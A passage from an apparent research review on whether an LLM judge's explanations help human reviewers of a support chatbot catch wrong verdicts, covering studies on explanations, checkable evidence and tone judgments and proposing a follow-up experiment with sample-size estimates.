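On the logic questions, people were right 36% of the time before the advice and 46% after it. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen the right answer when either they or the advice had it. Their confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones, so the team couldn't use Tom's confidence in a grade to choose which of his decisions to check.

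### Explanations without a verdict

The largest gain from explanations comes from a very small study. *LLM4Trust* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) had 20 volunteers answer 12 questions about how much one member of an online network would trust another, using a diagram of who already trusted whom. They answered each question once without and once with a language model's step-by-step explanation. With explanations, their accuracy was 29% higher and their confidence 25% higher.

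The researchers hid the model's final answer so that people would read the explanation carefully, which left the volunteers with no verdict to accept or reject. The study therefore shows that explanations can teach people how to solve a problem, but it doesn't show that they help people catch a wrong answer. The models were right only about two-thirds of the time on the same data, but Wang and colleagues don't analyze separately the questions on which the explanation led to a wrong answer. Volunteers also saw every question twice, so repetition may account for some of the improvement.

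Still, a judge's display could do something similar by showing Tom the passage the judge marks as important and hiding the verdict until he has graded the reply.

### What people can check

Most of these results make sense if an explanation helps people only when they can check it against something other than the judge's word. Someone who reads a quotation from a website may reach a different conclusion from the judge, which may have misunderstood it. But a fluent argument for a wrong verdict can look just like one for a right verdict. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, a contradiction helped people recognize some of the wrong arguments, because anyone can compare 213 million with 430 million.

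Schemmer and colleagues argue that if an AI system's errors follow no pattern a person can recognise, the person can't do better than always accepting its advice or always rejecting it, depending on which of the two is more accurate on average. To improve on that, an explanation has to make some of the errors recognisable, which the judge's explanation for the reply about the sale coat did not.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used an AI system's explanations more tended to report relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on it less. These are correlations, so people may have looked at the evidence because they already doubted the system.

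Two results fit this account less well. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who had links but didn't click them did slightly better on wrong answers than people without links. Perhaps the links reminded them that the answer might need checking. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged 59% of answers correctly with the full reasoning and 47% with the answer alone. They may have been able to check individual steps of a solution that they couldn't have produced themselves. The groups were small, though, and the difference may be mostly noise.

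### From facts to tone

The results on fact-checking should carry over fairly well to the shop's refund criterion. Tom has an easier job than Jain and colleagues' raters, because he has one short policy to consult instead of the whole web. But he would see fewer mistakes, because the shop's judge is wrong on about 15% of replies, while the AI was wrong on 40% of Jain and colleagues' difficult sentences and about half the items in the other experiments. If Tom checks the policy 20 times and finds three errors, he may start to skip the check when he is busy.

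The exam questions in Palod and colleagues' study resemble a different part of Tom's work, where the chatbot gives technical advice that he can follow but could not work out for himself. He might then need a test or a second expert more than an explanation. If the chatbot wrote a program for a customer, for example, he would learn more by running it than by reading the judge's account of why it should work.

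Verdicts about tone are harder to check. Suppose the judge fails a reply because "as already stated" sounds impatient. Tom can see that the phrase is there, but he can't look up whether it is rude. He has to rely on his own opinion, which the judge's explanation may already have changed. Researchers can't tell whether it changed for the better without a standard from someone else, such as Ruth's grades, and even Ruth might accept either grade for some replies.

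*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that people are less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks, but also that AI advice can influence moral judgements even when the advice is inconsistent. Tom might therefore reject good verdicts on tone because he doubts that a machine can judge it, or accept bad ones because he has nothing to check them against. None of the experiments on explanations and sources shows which is more likely.

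Helpfulness mixes questions of fact and taste. Whether a reply answers everything the customer asked is close to a matter of fact, which Tom can check by reading the customer's message, while its clarity to the customer is closer to a matter of taste. A team that splits the criterion in two can at least apply the research on fact-checking to the factual part.

### The missing experiment

No experiment described here has tested whether explanations help people accept right verdicts and reject wrong ones when an LLM judge grades tone or helpfulness. Researchers could run one using real support-desk replies, with one criterion about policy and one about tone. Several experienced people would grade each reply twice, some weeks apart, and the main analysis would use only the replies that everyone graded the same way both times.

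The participants should be people who manage chatbots or work in support. Each would see one of four displays: the verdict alone, the verdict with the judge's explanation, the verdict with something to check it against, or all three. For the policy criterion, the thing to check against would be the policy. For tone, it could be a few similar replies that the experts had already graded. Half the participants would grade each reply before seeing the verdict, so that the researchers can calculate Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. The other half would not, because grading first makes people think harder, and many real users won't do it. A further group would grade without any verdict, to show how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway.

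The judge should be wrong about as often as it is in real use. At an error rate of 15%, each person would have to grade about 53 replies to see eight wrong verdicts. Suppose people accept 50% of wrong verdicts with one display and 40% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 390 decisions about wrong verdicts per display if the decisions were independent. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, so 660 is more realistic, which means about 83 people per display for each criterion. Palod and colleagues had about 100 decisions about wrong verdicts in each group. Researchers should also bring the same people back after a month, because practice changed the results at DeepMind.

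If checking is what helps people tell right verdicts from wrong, they should reject more wrong verdicts on refunds when they have the policy, and the explanation alone should make them accept more verdicts, both right and wrong. The results for verdicts on tone are harder to predict. If graded examples help with tone as much as the policy helps with refunds, teams could easily collect them from people like Ruth. If nothing helps, Tom's review of the judge's verdicts on tone would add little, and the shop would do better to have Ruth grade a sample of the replies for tone.
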